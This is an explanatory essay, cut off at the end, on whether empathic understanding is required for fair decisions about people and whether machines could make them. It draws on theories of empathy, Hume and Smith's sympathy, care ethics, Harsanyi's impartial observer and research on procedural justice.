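# Empathic Understanding and Fair Decisions: Can Machines Share What Others Feel?

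## What is empathic understanding, and what is the argument against machine deciders?

Empathic understanding is the ability to grasp another person's emotions and motives from that person's point of view. Most people would like a judge, a doctor or a benefits officer to have some of it. Certain philosophers, lawyers and psychologists go further and hold that a decision about a person is fair only if whoever makes it can feel something of what that person feels. On that view, a machine without feelings is unfit to judge people, however accurate it is. Courts already use software in such decisions. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, lists bail, prison sentences, prison placement and parole among the decisions it now influences. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used in the administration of justice as high-risk.

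The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a term from aesthetics that the philosopher Theodor Lipps had turned into a theory of how we know other minds. Lipps thought that we recognise anger in a face by inwardly imitating it. Earlier writers in English had used "sympathy" for nearly everything in this area, and "empathy" now has a similarly broad range of meanings. In *The Nature of Empathy*, Spaulding, Svetlova and Read list several: feeling what another person feels, feeling bad for someone who suffers, understanding what someone feels, and imagining oneself in someone's place.

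### One defendant, several responses

Suppose a court has convicted a mother of two small children of taking money from her employer over eighteen months. She has no earlier convictions and has admitted everything. Her greatest fear is that the children will go into care. The judge has to choose between prison and a suspended sentence.

The judge might use cognitive empathy to work out from the file and the defendant's answers that she is frightened and ashamed, and why, while feeling nothing in particular. Spaulding and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The judge can reason from general knowledge about how people behave, or imagine standing in the dock and attribute the resulting state of mind to the defendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry doubts that "cognitive empathy" is a good name, because it tends to cover any way of working out what someone feels.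 Inferring that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression and what textbooks say about depression would qualify. People usually expect empathy to involve knowing the feeling somehow from the inside.

Or the judge might feel a dread like the defendant's because the defendant feels it, which is called affective sharing. It differs from emotional contagion, in which a person catches a feeling from others without recognising that it came from them. If the defendant's relatives are weeping in the gallery, the judge may become gloomy, blame a bad night's sleep, and still be gloomy in the next case. Panic spreads through crowds this way, and perhaps crying does among newborns, although some psychologists suspect that the babies just find the noise unpleasant.

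Compassion differs from affective sharing. A compassionate judge is sorry for the woman and would like to spare her suffering, but need not feel any dread. Philosophers often call this attitude sympathy and reserve "compassion" for serious misfortunes, such as losing one's children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough to produce sympathy. Affective sharing can lead to compassion, but it can also prevent it. A judge overwhelmed by the woman's fear may mainly want the hearing to end. Psychologists call this self-focused reaction personal distress.

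In life these responses occur together. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also resent losing the afternoon. Introspection is a poor guide to which of these responses is influencing someone, including a judge who reports having "felt for" a defendant.

### What sharing a feeling involves

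*What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?* (de Vignemont and Jacob, 2012) gives the most exact account of empathy as sharing. It sets out five conditions for a person X to empathise with a person Y, each of which excludes a case that people easily confuse with empathy.

1. *Affectivity.* X is in some affective state, s\*. Someone who never suffers from vertigo can tell from a walker's behaviour at a cliff edge that the walker has it. The observer knows what the walker feels but has no feeling of the kind, so this is ordinary mind reading.
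2. *Similarity.* X's state s\* resembles Y's state, s. A nurse who vaccinates a screaming infant may feel sorry for him. Feeling sorry is an affective state, but it is nothing like a pain in the shoulder.
3. *Causal path.* Y's being in s causes X to be in s\*. If a fire alarm frightens the judge and the defendant at the same moment, their fears match, but neither got the fear from the other.
4. *Ascription.* X is aware of Y's being in s. In a crowd panic, people can catch the fear around them without registering that the others are afraid.
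5. *Caring.* X cares about Y's affective life. Without this, the process may never start. In one brain-imaging study that de Vignemont and Jacob cite, men responded less to another person's pain if that person had earlier treated them unfairly.

The fourth condition was too weak as it stood. Suppose X catches Y's anxiety without knowing where it came from, and a third person then mentions that Y is anxious. X now meets the first four conditions but has not empathised with Y, because one process produced the feeling and a separate one produced the knowledge. De Vignemont and Jacob therefore require that X's being in s\* itself make X aware that Y's state is the cause.

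De Vignemont and Jacob explain fairly precisely how alike the two states must be, at least for pain. Ordinary pain has a sensory component, which registers where the injury is and how intense the pain is, and an affective component, its unpleasantness. These are separable, since after certain drugs or operations patients still feel pain but no longer mind it. Suppose that the infant's six-year-old sister and his mother are also present in the vaccination example. The sister tenses up as if the needle were about to enter her own shoulder. She is imagining the sensory side of pain in her own body, which de Vignemont and Jacob class as contagion. Only the mother empathises, because she imagines the unpleasantness without locating it anywhere in herself, and her experience is about her son.

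Some of the evidence for this division comes from three experiments. In the first, people who watched a needle enter a hand showed automatic inhibition of the muscles in their own corresponding hand, whether or not the experimenters asked them to think about how the other person felt. In the second, people who merely saw an arrow signalling that their partner was receiving a painful stimulus showed activity in the affective regions but not in the sensorimotor ones. In the third, participants learned that certain neurological patients felt pain at a light touch but none from surgery. Their affective regions responded when a cotton swab touched a patient's hand, but not when a needle went in, so the response followed what the patient felt and had little to do with the sight of the needle. These findings concern physical pain, and de Vignemont and Jacob do not assume that fear or shame work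 in the same way.

Still, it gives some idea of how much the sharing view requires of the judge. A partial, imagined version of the woman's dread would be enough, as long as the judge knows the dread is hers.

Other writers loosen the similarity condition. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that a person's feelings fit the other's situation better than his own. An adult might feel sad while watching a child play happily, because the child is gravely ill and does not know it. Hoffman's definition counts this as empathy, but De Vignemont and Jacob would call it sympathy. A court could easily face a similar case if a defendant is calm only because nobody has made clear to her how long she may be imprisoned.

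### Empathy without sharing

A rival tradition denies that empathy involves sharing. It goes back to phenomenology, the philosophical school around Edmund Husserl that set out to describe experience as the subject lives it, and Zahavi and Rochat (2015) defend it in *Empathy ≠ sharing*. A parent can grasp that a child is afraid of the dark without feeling that fear. A harder case for the sharing view is a man who sees his colleague's distress at being demoted and is delighted by it. Zahavi and Rochat count this as empathy too, because the man is directly acquainted with the distress in his colleague's face and voice, even though he enjoys it. He would not get that acquaintance from hearing about the distress later. Following the phenomenologist Max Scheler, they add that cruelty depends on the same sensitivity, since a cruel person has to be aware of the pain he causes.

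Their second objection is to the word "share". If X comes to have a feeling like Y's, two people have similar feelings, but sharing in the strict sense is mutual. Edith Stein, who wrote her doctoral thesis on empathy under Husserl during the First World War, gave the example of people who read in a newspaper's special edition that a fortress has fallen. Each is glad and sees that the others are glad, and the gladness becomes *ours*. This does not happen between a judge and a defendant, because the defendant is not aware of dreading anything together with the judge. Strictly speaking, then, even a judge who trembles on the defendant's behalf does not share her fear, and "affective sharing" is a conventional label for a similarity between two people's feelings that has a certain cause.

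Stein's position is closer to the sharing view than Zahavi's is, though the two are often cited together as its critics. Dullstein, in *Direct perception and simulation*, reconstructs Stein's account in three phases. First, we become vaguely aware of the other person's state. Next, we are drawn into it and look with her at whatever she fears or enjoys, so that in a way we relive the state. Finally, we step back and take in the whole as an object. The middle phase contains something very like de Vignemont and Jacob's similarity condition. But Stein insisted that the relived feeling never becomes our own and remains the presentation of a feeling that only the other person has at first hand.

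Dullstein concludes that the two camps are largely talking about different things. Zahavi means the basic awareness that another person is in some state. De Vignemont and Jacob mean a richer grasp of what that state is like for her, and on Dullstein's reading they presuppose the basic awareness. The judge who empathises in their sense already knows that the woman is afraid, and gains some sense of what it is like to fear what she fears.

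Zahavi's view doesn't require a matching feeling for empathy, but it does require experience. For the phenomenologists, empathy is itself an experience, a way of being conscious of someone else. A machine with no experience at all would therefore lack empathy just as surely as it would lack a matching fear.

### Two senses of "simulate"

People who doubt that machines can empathise tend to say that a machine only *simulates* emotion, but "simulate" has two opposing meanings here.

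In the philosophy of mind, simulation is a theory of how people understand one another. To guess a chess opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and aims, decide what I would do, and attribute that decision to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) discusses several definitions of mental simulation. The one it presents as the most plausible says that a state M\* is a mental simulation of a state M if both are mental states, M\* resembles M in some significant respects, and the kind of mechanism that produces M in its normal use produces M\* in a secondary one. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and I picture one with no banana in sight. My image is a mental simulation of her visual experience because it resembles that experience and comes from my visual system, which is normally used for seeing.

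Neither resemblance nor reuse is enough alone for simulation. If I picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, I am reusing my visual system, but it would be odd to say I am simulating her experience. The opposite case, resemblance without reuse, is more relevant here. In the encyclopedia's example, a super-reasoner called Rosanna produces an image of a banana by calculating from her vast knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles Lisa's experience, but she reached it through theory, without reusing her own visual system. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this sort of objection to definitions based on resemblance, and the encyclopedia compares Rosanna's process to a computer simulation.

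In the second sense, simulation means modelling a process in a computer program. The program may or may not have the property it models. A program that models a pocket calculator really does add, but one that models a storm doesn't produce rain. Whether a program that modelled fear would feel it depends on what consciousness is, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. Computer simulation doesn't by definition involve any mental state, whereas every definition of mental simulation that the encyclopedia considers requires both the simulating state and the simulated state to be mental.

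De Vignemont and Jacob use "simulate" to explain how sharing comes about. The mother simulates her son's pain by running her own pain system "off-line", without being injured herself. Schenk uses the word for what is left when sharing is absent, writing that only an agent with affective capacities can "truly share, and not merely simulate" another's inner states. A program that predicts from the defendant's file that she is frightened simulates her fear, at most, in Schenk's sense, since a program with no fear of its own has no fear system to reuse.

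### Two grounds of legitimacy

Schenk contrasts empathic understanding with mechanical objectivity, the ideal of reaching outcomes by applying fixed rules with as little personal judgement as possible. The term comes from historians of science, who used it to describe, for example, the preference for photographs over drawings by skilled but fallible artists. Modern law and bureaucracy partly follow this ideal. The sociologist Max Weber traced the authority of modern administration to rules that officials apply "without regard for persons". In most settings people would take that phrase as praise, because like cases are decided alike and nobody gets special treatment. People need self-discipline to follow rules this way, but a machine does it without effort. On this ideal, a machine's lack of a mind is an advantage because nothing tempts it to depart from the rules.

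Mechanical objectivity does not guarantee fairness or accuracy. As Schenk points out, an algorithm that predicts reoffending may always give the same output for the same input and still discriminate against a racial group or predict badly. Bias and unreliability are separate faults, and both differ from the lack of empathy that concerns the defenders of empathy. Critics have accused COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that American courts use, of bias against Black defendants. Better data and design could in principle answer that criticism, but not the objection that the program is heartless.

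The opposing ideal holds that a decision is legitimate when it rests on a full understanding of the particular person. Schenk defines empathic understanding as the capacity to share another's emotional and motivational states, and ties it to what psychologists call experiential mind, the capacity to feel, as opposed to the capacity to plan and act. Schenk reports three arguments for empathic understanding. Some writers hold that moral judgement grows out of feeling more than principles. The best-known version of this view is the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which starts from the practice of looking after people. Others treat empathy as a source of evidence, since a defendant's motives and a victim's feelings are among the facts of a case. Finally, people with a lot at stake may want to deal with someone who can understand their worries.

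Schenk gives the example of a driver who faces a parking ticket for being three minutes late because she was helping a friend find her keys. Issuing the ticket would be consistent, while tearing it up would take her circumstances into account but give her leniency that the next driver, late for a more ordinary reason, will not get. The same conflict arises in court, with higher stakes. Suppose two mothers with equally clean records have stolen the same sum. By the standard of mechanical objectivity, they should receive the same sentence, and a difference that depends on how vividly the judge felt each mother's fear is arbitrary. From the standpoint of empathic understanding, giving both the same sentence looks unjust if one family would come through it and the other would not.

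Both are ideal types, and Schenk allows that real procedures mix them. Schenk uses them to describe what people *consider* legitimate, which is why the paper goes on to a survey experiment. The argument against machine deciders is about whether a decision is rightful, which is a different question from whether people accept it as rightful.

### The argument

Most of the argument's materials are in Schenk's description of empathic understanding, though Schenk describes the ideal without arguing that it is correct. Set out in steps, it runs:

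1. A fair decision about people must take account of the feelings of those it affects.
2. Only a decider with empathic understanding can do this properly.
3. Empathic understanding requires sharing the other person's feelings.
4. Only a being that can itself have experiences can share a feeling.
5. Machines have no experiences.
6. Therefore machines cannot decide such cases fairly.

Premises 3 to 5 imply that machines lack empathic understanding. Adding premise 2 implies that they cannot take proper account of anyone's feelings, and adding premise 1 implies that their decisions are not fair. The argument does not depend on accuracy, so its conclusion applies to a program that always picked the sentence an ideally wise judge would have picked as much as to a crude one. "Such cases" are those in which somebody's feelings bear on the right answer, so the argument does not rule out using machines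 to check facts or add up invoices.

To support premise 2, Schenk quotes Fabian, who wrote in 2020 about automated justice that judging requires both knowledge of the law and the empathetic ability to understand the emotions and motives behind what people do. Fabian mentions understanding emotions but not sharing them. Premise 3 adds the sharing, and the argument is valid only if "empathic understanding" means the same thing in both premises. If it meant cognitive empathy in premise 2, a decider could satisfy that premise without feeling anything, and whether machines feel would no longer matter to the argument. A follower of Zahavi would reject premise 3 for a different reason, but could rebuild the argument without it by holding that empathy is an experience in its own right and that something without experiences cannot have empathy.

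Premise 5 has the weakest support in Schenk's paper. The research it cites found that people attribute less capacity for experience to AI than to human beings, and that the amount varies with the person and with how the machine is presented. These findings describe people's beliefs about AI, rather than whether AI has experiences. The premise is also ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on how it is read. If it means that no existing machine has experiences, the argument applies to software that courts could buy now but might not apply to later generations. If it means that no machine could ever have experiences, the argument excludes machines permanently, but the premise then needs a theory of consciousness to support it.

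The premises belong to three different disputes. Premise 1 is a moral claim about whether feelings should count. Premises 2 and 3 concern what a decider needs to make them count, and premises 4 and 5 concern what kinds of thing can feel. People who agree about one of these often disagree about another. For example, a lawyer who wants judges to keep feelings out of sentencing rejects premise 1 and doesn't need an opinion about whether machines can feel.

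## Why should a fair decision take account of how people feel?

Anyone who defends Premise 1 has to explain which feelings count, and at what stage of a decision. If a housing officer moved a dying man out of his flat to save a week's paperwork, most people would call it unfair, and the man's distress would be a large part of their reason. But they would also object if a tax inspector cut a bill because the taxpayer was upset.

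### Sympathy and the impartial spectator

The eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith thought that moral judgement begins in feeling. Both used the word "sympathy" for the way feelings pass from one person to another, which is closer to affective sharing than to compassion. Hume argues in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that we never perceive another person's passion directly. We notice its effects in a face or a voice, infer the passion, and form an idea of it so lively that it becomes the passion itself. Hume thought that seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heating for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. On this account, we approve of kindness because we sympathise with the people who benefit from it. If that is how moral approval works, a judgement about someone's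 treatment that ignored how anybody felt would have no basis.

Hume had to explain why we think honesty equally admirable in England and in China when we sympathise more with friends than with strangers and more with compatriots than with foreigners. His answer is that we correct for our position, much as we allow for distance when we judge the beauty of a face twenty paces away. A man may feel more affection for his loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is more admirable. He takes up what Hume calls "steady and general points of view" and considers how each man's character affects the people who deal with him. Sometimes people's feelings don't change to match this judgement, but they at least correct their language.

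Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gives imagination a larger role. He argues that we cannot sense what our brother suffers on the rack, so we have to imagine ourselves in his situation. Sympathy therefore depends more on a person's circumstances than on the emotion he displays. We blush for a rude man even when he feels no embarrassment himself. An angry man repels us, and we side with the people he is threatening, until we learn what provoked him. A judge who followed Smith would want to know how the mother came to take the money, and what would happen to her children, before responding to her tears.

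That judge would also have to enter the employer's situation, and then judge from outside both. To compare our own interests with someone else's, Smith writes, we must look at them "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either of us. Smith calls this person the impartial spectator. He gives the example of a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith credits this to reason, principle and conscience, by which the man recognizes that he is only one of the multitude, and not to the "soft power of humanity".

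Hume himself raised the most serious objection to using sympathy in courts. He says that if we took each case separately, humane feeling would lead us to decide against the laws of justice as often as with them. Judges take from a poor man to give to a rich one, and hand the earnings of the industrious to the dissolute. A single just decision may do more harm than good, and only the whole scheme of law benefits everybody. Smith agrees, and says that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even if he would gain far more than the rich man would lose, which counts against the mother. Hume still thinks our approval of justice comes from sympathy, but with everyone who lives under the rules, not only the person in the dock.

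This objection narrows premise 1 but doesn't refute it. Hume was thinking of property disputes, in which the rule determines the answer. Sentencing rules often leave the judge a choice and require her to consider the particulars of the case when she makes it. Lawyers disagree about how much discretion of this kind the law gives judges.

It is also unclear how impartial the spectator can be. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, collects three standard criticisms: the spectator absorbs the biases of its society, nobody has a clear procedure for consulting it, and we can't tell in advance whether its advice is justified. Smith unintentionally illustrates the first when he reports that mere poverty excites little compassion, while a fall from riches to poverty excites a great deal. A spectator who shared this reaction would treat a ruined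 merchant better than a beggar with the same needs. Tomczak suggests that an AI system trained on a much wider range of circumstances could serve as an outside check on our imagined spectator, but concedes that it might amplify our errors. He also concedes that following moral rules is not enough for true sympathy, which requires an understanding of emotions.

Moving the spectator further away is also only a partial remedy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, sympathy and an ideal observer work against each other, because sympathy reduces the distance between people and the observer creates it. Hume and Smith need both, and neither gives a rule for when to stop correcting sympathy.

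### Care for a particular person

The encyclopedia links Hume and Smith to Michael Slote, a contemporary philosopher in the ethics of care movement. The movement grew out of Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Gilligan complained that psychologists ranked reasoning from abstract principles above reasoning about relationships and so treated many women's moral thinking as immature.

Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) made care a political idea. Tronto divides care into noticing a need, accepting responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and finding out how the recipient responds. The last phase bears most directly on premise 1. Suppose the court suspends the mother's sentence on condition that she report to a probation office every weekday at half past three, when her children come out of school. Other offenders may barely notice the same condition, but every afternoon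 it revives her fear that someone will report the children as neglected. If the court never asks how the condition affects her, it will believe it has treated her like everybody else.

Critics usually object that care favours whoever is close. A benefits officer who spends the morning on one distressed applicant has less time for the people in the queue, some of whom may be worse off but less good at showing it. Tronto calls this danger parochialism, and she also warns of paternalism, the carer's tendency to assume that she knows best. She responds by tying care to a theory of justice and to democratic institutions, which decide whose needs come first. She thereby concedes that attention to feelings is not enough to make a decision fair. Premise 1 still stands, because it is only the claim that a fair decision requires such attention.

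Slote goes further in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), where he holds that an action is wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. He applies the same test to laws and institutions. He also accepts much of empathy's partiality. We respond more strongly to a child drowning in front of us than to one dying far away, and Slote thinks our obligation to the nearer child is stronger too.

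On this theory, the decider's capacity for empathy is part of what makes a decision right, which is more than premise 1 requires. This creates a problem when two officers award the same applicant the same benefit for the same stated reasons, one out of concern and the other to finish work sooner. Under Slote's test, the second award can count as wrong. Most people would think less of the second officer, but it is hard to see what the applicant could complain about. Hume has a similar problem because he thought actions were virtuous or vicious only as signs of the agent's character.

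Slote's defenders could reply that an indifferent officer will eventually overlook something that matters. They are probably right, but on this argument empathy is valuable because it helps officers get things right, and an officer who got them right by some other means would do equally well.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi expressed the idea of Smith's spectator mathematically. In Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), a millionaire says he prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. His preference may be reasonable, but it is not a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between capitalism and socialism as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society.

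Suppose the society has n members, and let uᵢ be the utility of person i, a number for how well things go for that person by his or her own preferences. An observer with an equal chance of being anybody gives each position a probability of 1/n. According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the observer should pick whichever arrangement has the highest expected utility, which is

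W = (1/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) = (1/n) Σuᵢ

Harsanyi's observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the society, so his expected utility is the average utility of everyone in it. When he imagines being another person, he imagines having that person's position, tastes, education and temperament, rather than keeping his own tastes. Harsanyi identifies the equal chances with Adam Smith's impartiality, and imagining other people's lives as they live them with Smith's sympathy.

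Harsanyi also reached the formula without the imagined lottery. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the usual conditions of rationality, such as consistency, and that the observer's moral preferences do too. He also assumed that the observer prefers one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. He proved that the observer must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities in which every weight is positive. If the observer also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal. Both the sum and the average fit the theorem, and for a fixed number of people they rank the options identically.

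Suppose a housing office has to empty one of two flats for repairs. Moving tenant A would cause A 8 units of distress, and moving tenant B would cause B 3. With two people, moving A lowers W by 8/2 = 4 and moving B lowers it by 3/2 = 1.5, so B should move. But if B is stoical and reported only a third of his distress, his true figure is 9. Moving him would then lower W by 4.5, so A should move instead. The decision changes if B's true distress is more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times the recorded figure.

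Even if B were more candid, the office would still need to know whether a unit of B's distress is as bad as a unit of A's. Harsanyi derives utilities from people's choices under risk. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the prize must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. Such choices show how strongly he wants one thing compared with another, but not whether he wants it more strongly than somebody else does. If we triple all of B's utilities, they still predict the same choices by B, but the office now moves A.

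Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing changes in people's utility from comparing their overall levels. To maximise W, a housing office has to compare the tenants' gains and losses, but it needn't know which tenant is happier overall. Other principles require it to compare levels instead. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society mainly by how its worst-off members fare, and an early version of his theory seemed to measure this by utility. Suppose a move would lower A's utility from 30 to 22, or B's from 12 to 9. Under Harsanyi's formula, the office would move B, who loses less. Under Rawls's principle, it would move A, because moving B would leave someone at 9, while moving A would leave nobody below 12. Both methods take account of how the tenants fare, so premise 1 can't settle which tenant should move.

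### Comparing one person's distress with another's

Harsanyi bases these comparisons on what he calls imaginative empathy. We imagine being in someone's position with that person's tastes and background, and ask how satisfied we would be. The method depends on a "similarity postulate", the assumption that, once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, other people react much as we would. The method is easy to misapply. For example, someone who hates seafood may forget to allow for the difference in taste and underestimate how much a fish lover enjoys cod.

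No experiment can test the postulate, because nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. The economist Lionel Robbins and many after him concluded that comparing different people's feelings has no scientific standing. Harsanyi replies that we already rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He thinks it would be inconsistent to accept that a neighbour enjoys his dinner but refuse to say that he enjoys it about as much as we would. Some decisions also can't be put off until the philosophical doubts are settled. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most, and letting everyone go hungry because of those doubts would not solve the problem.

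The inconsistency charge is less convincing than the practical point, because you can be sure that a neighbour is in pain and still have no idea whether his pain is twice your own. Harsanyi admits that such estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, particularly across cultures, and that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

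One way to avoid guessing is to give everybody the same scale, with 1 for a person's best outcome and 0 for the worst. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this "zero-one rule" is the only way to compare preferences and that it is unfair. Weintraub rejects his arguments that it is the only way. The housing case shows why the rule is unfair. If staying and moving were the only outcomes on the scale, each tenant would lose exactly 1 by moving, and the rule would treat mild annoyance and despair as equal. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, prefers an idea of the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who used the smallest noticeable change in happiness as a unit. The office could then in principle count the noticeable steps by which each tenant's life would get worse,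 but it would have to assume that one step matters as much in A's life as in B's, which is itself a comparison between persons.

Other critics doubt that anyone can imagine what Harsanyi asks them to. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that people have attributes an observer could not acquire without becoming somebody else. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, gives Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. She cannot imagine being herself and born in either century. Adler's observer therefore cares about the person for his own sake and considers which outcome would be better for him, without trying to imagine herself in his place. Adler calls this attitude sympathy, and it is close to what psychologists call compassion.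 If Adler is right, one can weigh people's welfare without sharing their feelings.

Gandjour argues that none of these proposals measures how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. Harsanyi proposed ratios for converting everyone's utilities to a common unit, but Gandjour thinks the resulting uniform scale misses differences in intensity. Adler's account, Gandjour thinks, can at most rank people's situations as better or worse. If so, a housing office cannot know that the figures are 8 and 3, but it might still judge that one tenant would end up worse off than the other, which is enough for a principle like Rawls's. Doubts about measurement are therefore a strong objection to calculating W but a much weaker one to premise 1, since an official who cannot measure distress exactly is not justified in treating it as zero.

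### Which feelings count, and when

Harsanyi's formula counts what people want rather than what they feel. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians added up pleasure and pain, but Harsanyi thought their psychology was out of date, since people want many things besides pleasant feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. A tenant's distress therefore matters in his theory because, and to the extent that, the tenant wants to avoid it.

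Even then the theory counts only what people would want if they were fully informed, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. If B panics because he wrongly believes he will never be allowed back, the office should correct that belief before it takes his panic into account. Harsanyi leaves out some preferences altogether, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, so a neighbour's enjoyment at seeing B evicted would not count as a reason to evict him.

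Excluding resentment would trouble a court. Smith's impartial spectator shares the resentment of people who have been wronged, and so can share the employer's anger at the mother's eighteen months of deceit. Harsanyi would apparently give no weight to the employer's wish to see her suffer. They cannot both be right, and attending more closely to the employer's feelings will not show which of them is, so somebody has to decide on other grounds which feelings should count.

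Adding up welfare also lets small troubles outweigh a large one. If moving A would take 8 units of welfare from A but spare ten neighbours one unit of annoyance each, moving A would raise the total. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about more than technical points of decision theory. Harsanyi's model expresses an ideal of impersonality, whereas Rawls's expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. A defender of premise 1 can side with Rawls and hold that ten minor annoyances cannot outweigh A's distress in the office's decision.

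A more damaging objection to the argument against machines is that feelings may matter in making rules but not in applying them. Harsanyi was himself a rule utilitarian. He thought the right act is the one required by whichever rule would produce the most utility if everyone followed it. In comparing rules, we have to assume that people know the rule and respond to it. If tenants learned that the office always moves whoever reports less distress, they would soon report more distress. The office might do better to think carefully about how moving affects people, adopt a rule that the more recent tenant moves, and then apply it without asking tenants how they feel.

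Hare defends a similar division of labour in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*. He argues that people should live by sound general principles nearly all the time and calculate directly only when choosing those principles, since they rarely know enough in the moment to calculate well. A clerk who applied the recent-tenant rule mechanically would take account of feelings only indirectly, through the rule, and a machine could do the same.

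The best reply is that good rules tend to contain exceptions. A legislator who knows that some recent tenants are dying will add a clause about serious hardship, and whoever applies that clause has to find out how a particular tenant is doing. Individual decisions then have to take account of feelings, but only where the rule requires it.

### Being heard

People also care about how officials reach a decision. In the 1970s the social psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged disputes in the laboratory. They compared hearings in which each side presented its own case with hearings in which the court's investigator collected the evidence. They reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975) that participants tended to find the first kind fairer, even when they lost. Psychologists now call this the voice effect. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued control over the evidence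 because they expected it to lead to a fairer result. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list of what makes a procedure seem fair, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, a chance to correct mistakes, and a requirement that the procedure reflect the concerns of the people it affects.

An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) showed that better results do not fully explain why people find a procedure fairer when they can speak. Some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others could comment only after it could no longer change, and the rest could not comment at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied Chicago residents' dealings with the police and courts,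 argues that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the community, and that an authority who listens treats them as members who matter.

These findings are about perceived legitimacy, so an unscrupulous official could exploit them by hiring someone to listen kindly and then discarding the notes. Tyler found that having a say does little for people who believe the authority ignored what they said. This offers some protection, but people can be wrong about whether they were ignored.

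A real duty to listen needs a different justification, and the example of the tenants provides one. If nobody speaks to B, the office will keep believing that his distress is 3 and will move the wrong person.

### Feelings as information, and feeling as a capacity

In that case, the office lacks a fact about B. It would be no better off with more emotional staff who had also failed to ask him. A decision can take account of feelings by responding to them as facts, which is different from the decider being able to feel. Premise 1 concerns only the facts, as do most of the reasons for accepting it. Harsanyi's formula includes a term for each member of the society but none for an outside observer's own emotions.

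Harsanyi thought that people estimate those terms by empathy. But his later *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes what they are estimating as psychological laws, the same for everyone, that link a person's circumstances and characteristics to their utility. He admits that we know these laws very imperfectly, but nothing in his description rules out learning them by study. Fontaine's *The homeless observer* (2010) finds that Harsanyi's own work moved in this direction between 1950 and the mid-1960s, from empathetic understanding towards the more distanced perspective of game theory.

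Hume and Smith are harder to classify. Neither expects a judge to feel something every time she judges. Smith remarks that a man in a grave mood can approve of a joke without laughing, and Hume allows people to correct their words when their feelings do not change. But both describe people who could have felt the right thing in another mood or from a better position. Hume thought that moral approval comes entirely from a kind of taste made up of feelings of pleasure and disgust. Someone who had never felt anything would have no such taste to correct, and could at best learn to predict the verdicts of people who have it. Premise 1 does not settle whether such predictions are good enough for a court or a housing office, because that is a question about deciders.

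## Does a judge need empathy to apply the law?

Premise 2 is that only a decider with empathic understanding can take proper account of people's feelings. American lawyers and politicians have argued about a legal version of this claim since 2005, when John Roberts told senators at his confirmation hearings for Chief Justice that judges are like umpires, who apply the rules and don't make them. Barack Obama, then a senator, voted against him. Obama said that precedent and the ordinary rules of interpretation settle 95 per cent of cases, so conservative and liberal justices mostly agree about them. In the other 5 per cent, he said, precedent and rules only get a judge through the twenty-fifth mile of a marathon, and the last mile depends on the judge's values and "the depth and breadth of one's empathy".

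In 2009, President Obama called empathy an essential ingredient of just decisions. His opponents took this as a promise to appoint judges who would favour the poor and minorities whatever the law said. They had some grounds, since he had told a Planned Parenthood conference in 2007 that he wanted judges who knew what it was like to be a teenage mother, or poor, or gay. His Supreme Court nominees avoided endorsing the idea, but one, Elena Kagan, told the Senate that a judge must try to see a case through each party's eyes and then decide it by "law all the way down".

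*In Defense of Judicial Empathy* (Colby, 2012) argues that Obama was right and that Kagan's two statements are compatible. Colby concedes that if law were mechanical, a computer would be the perfect judge, but he thinks law isn't mechanical and adds that computers cannot empathise.

### Tests that require weighing

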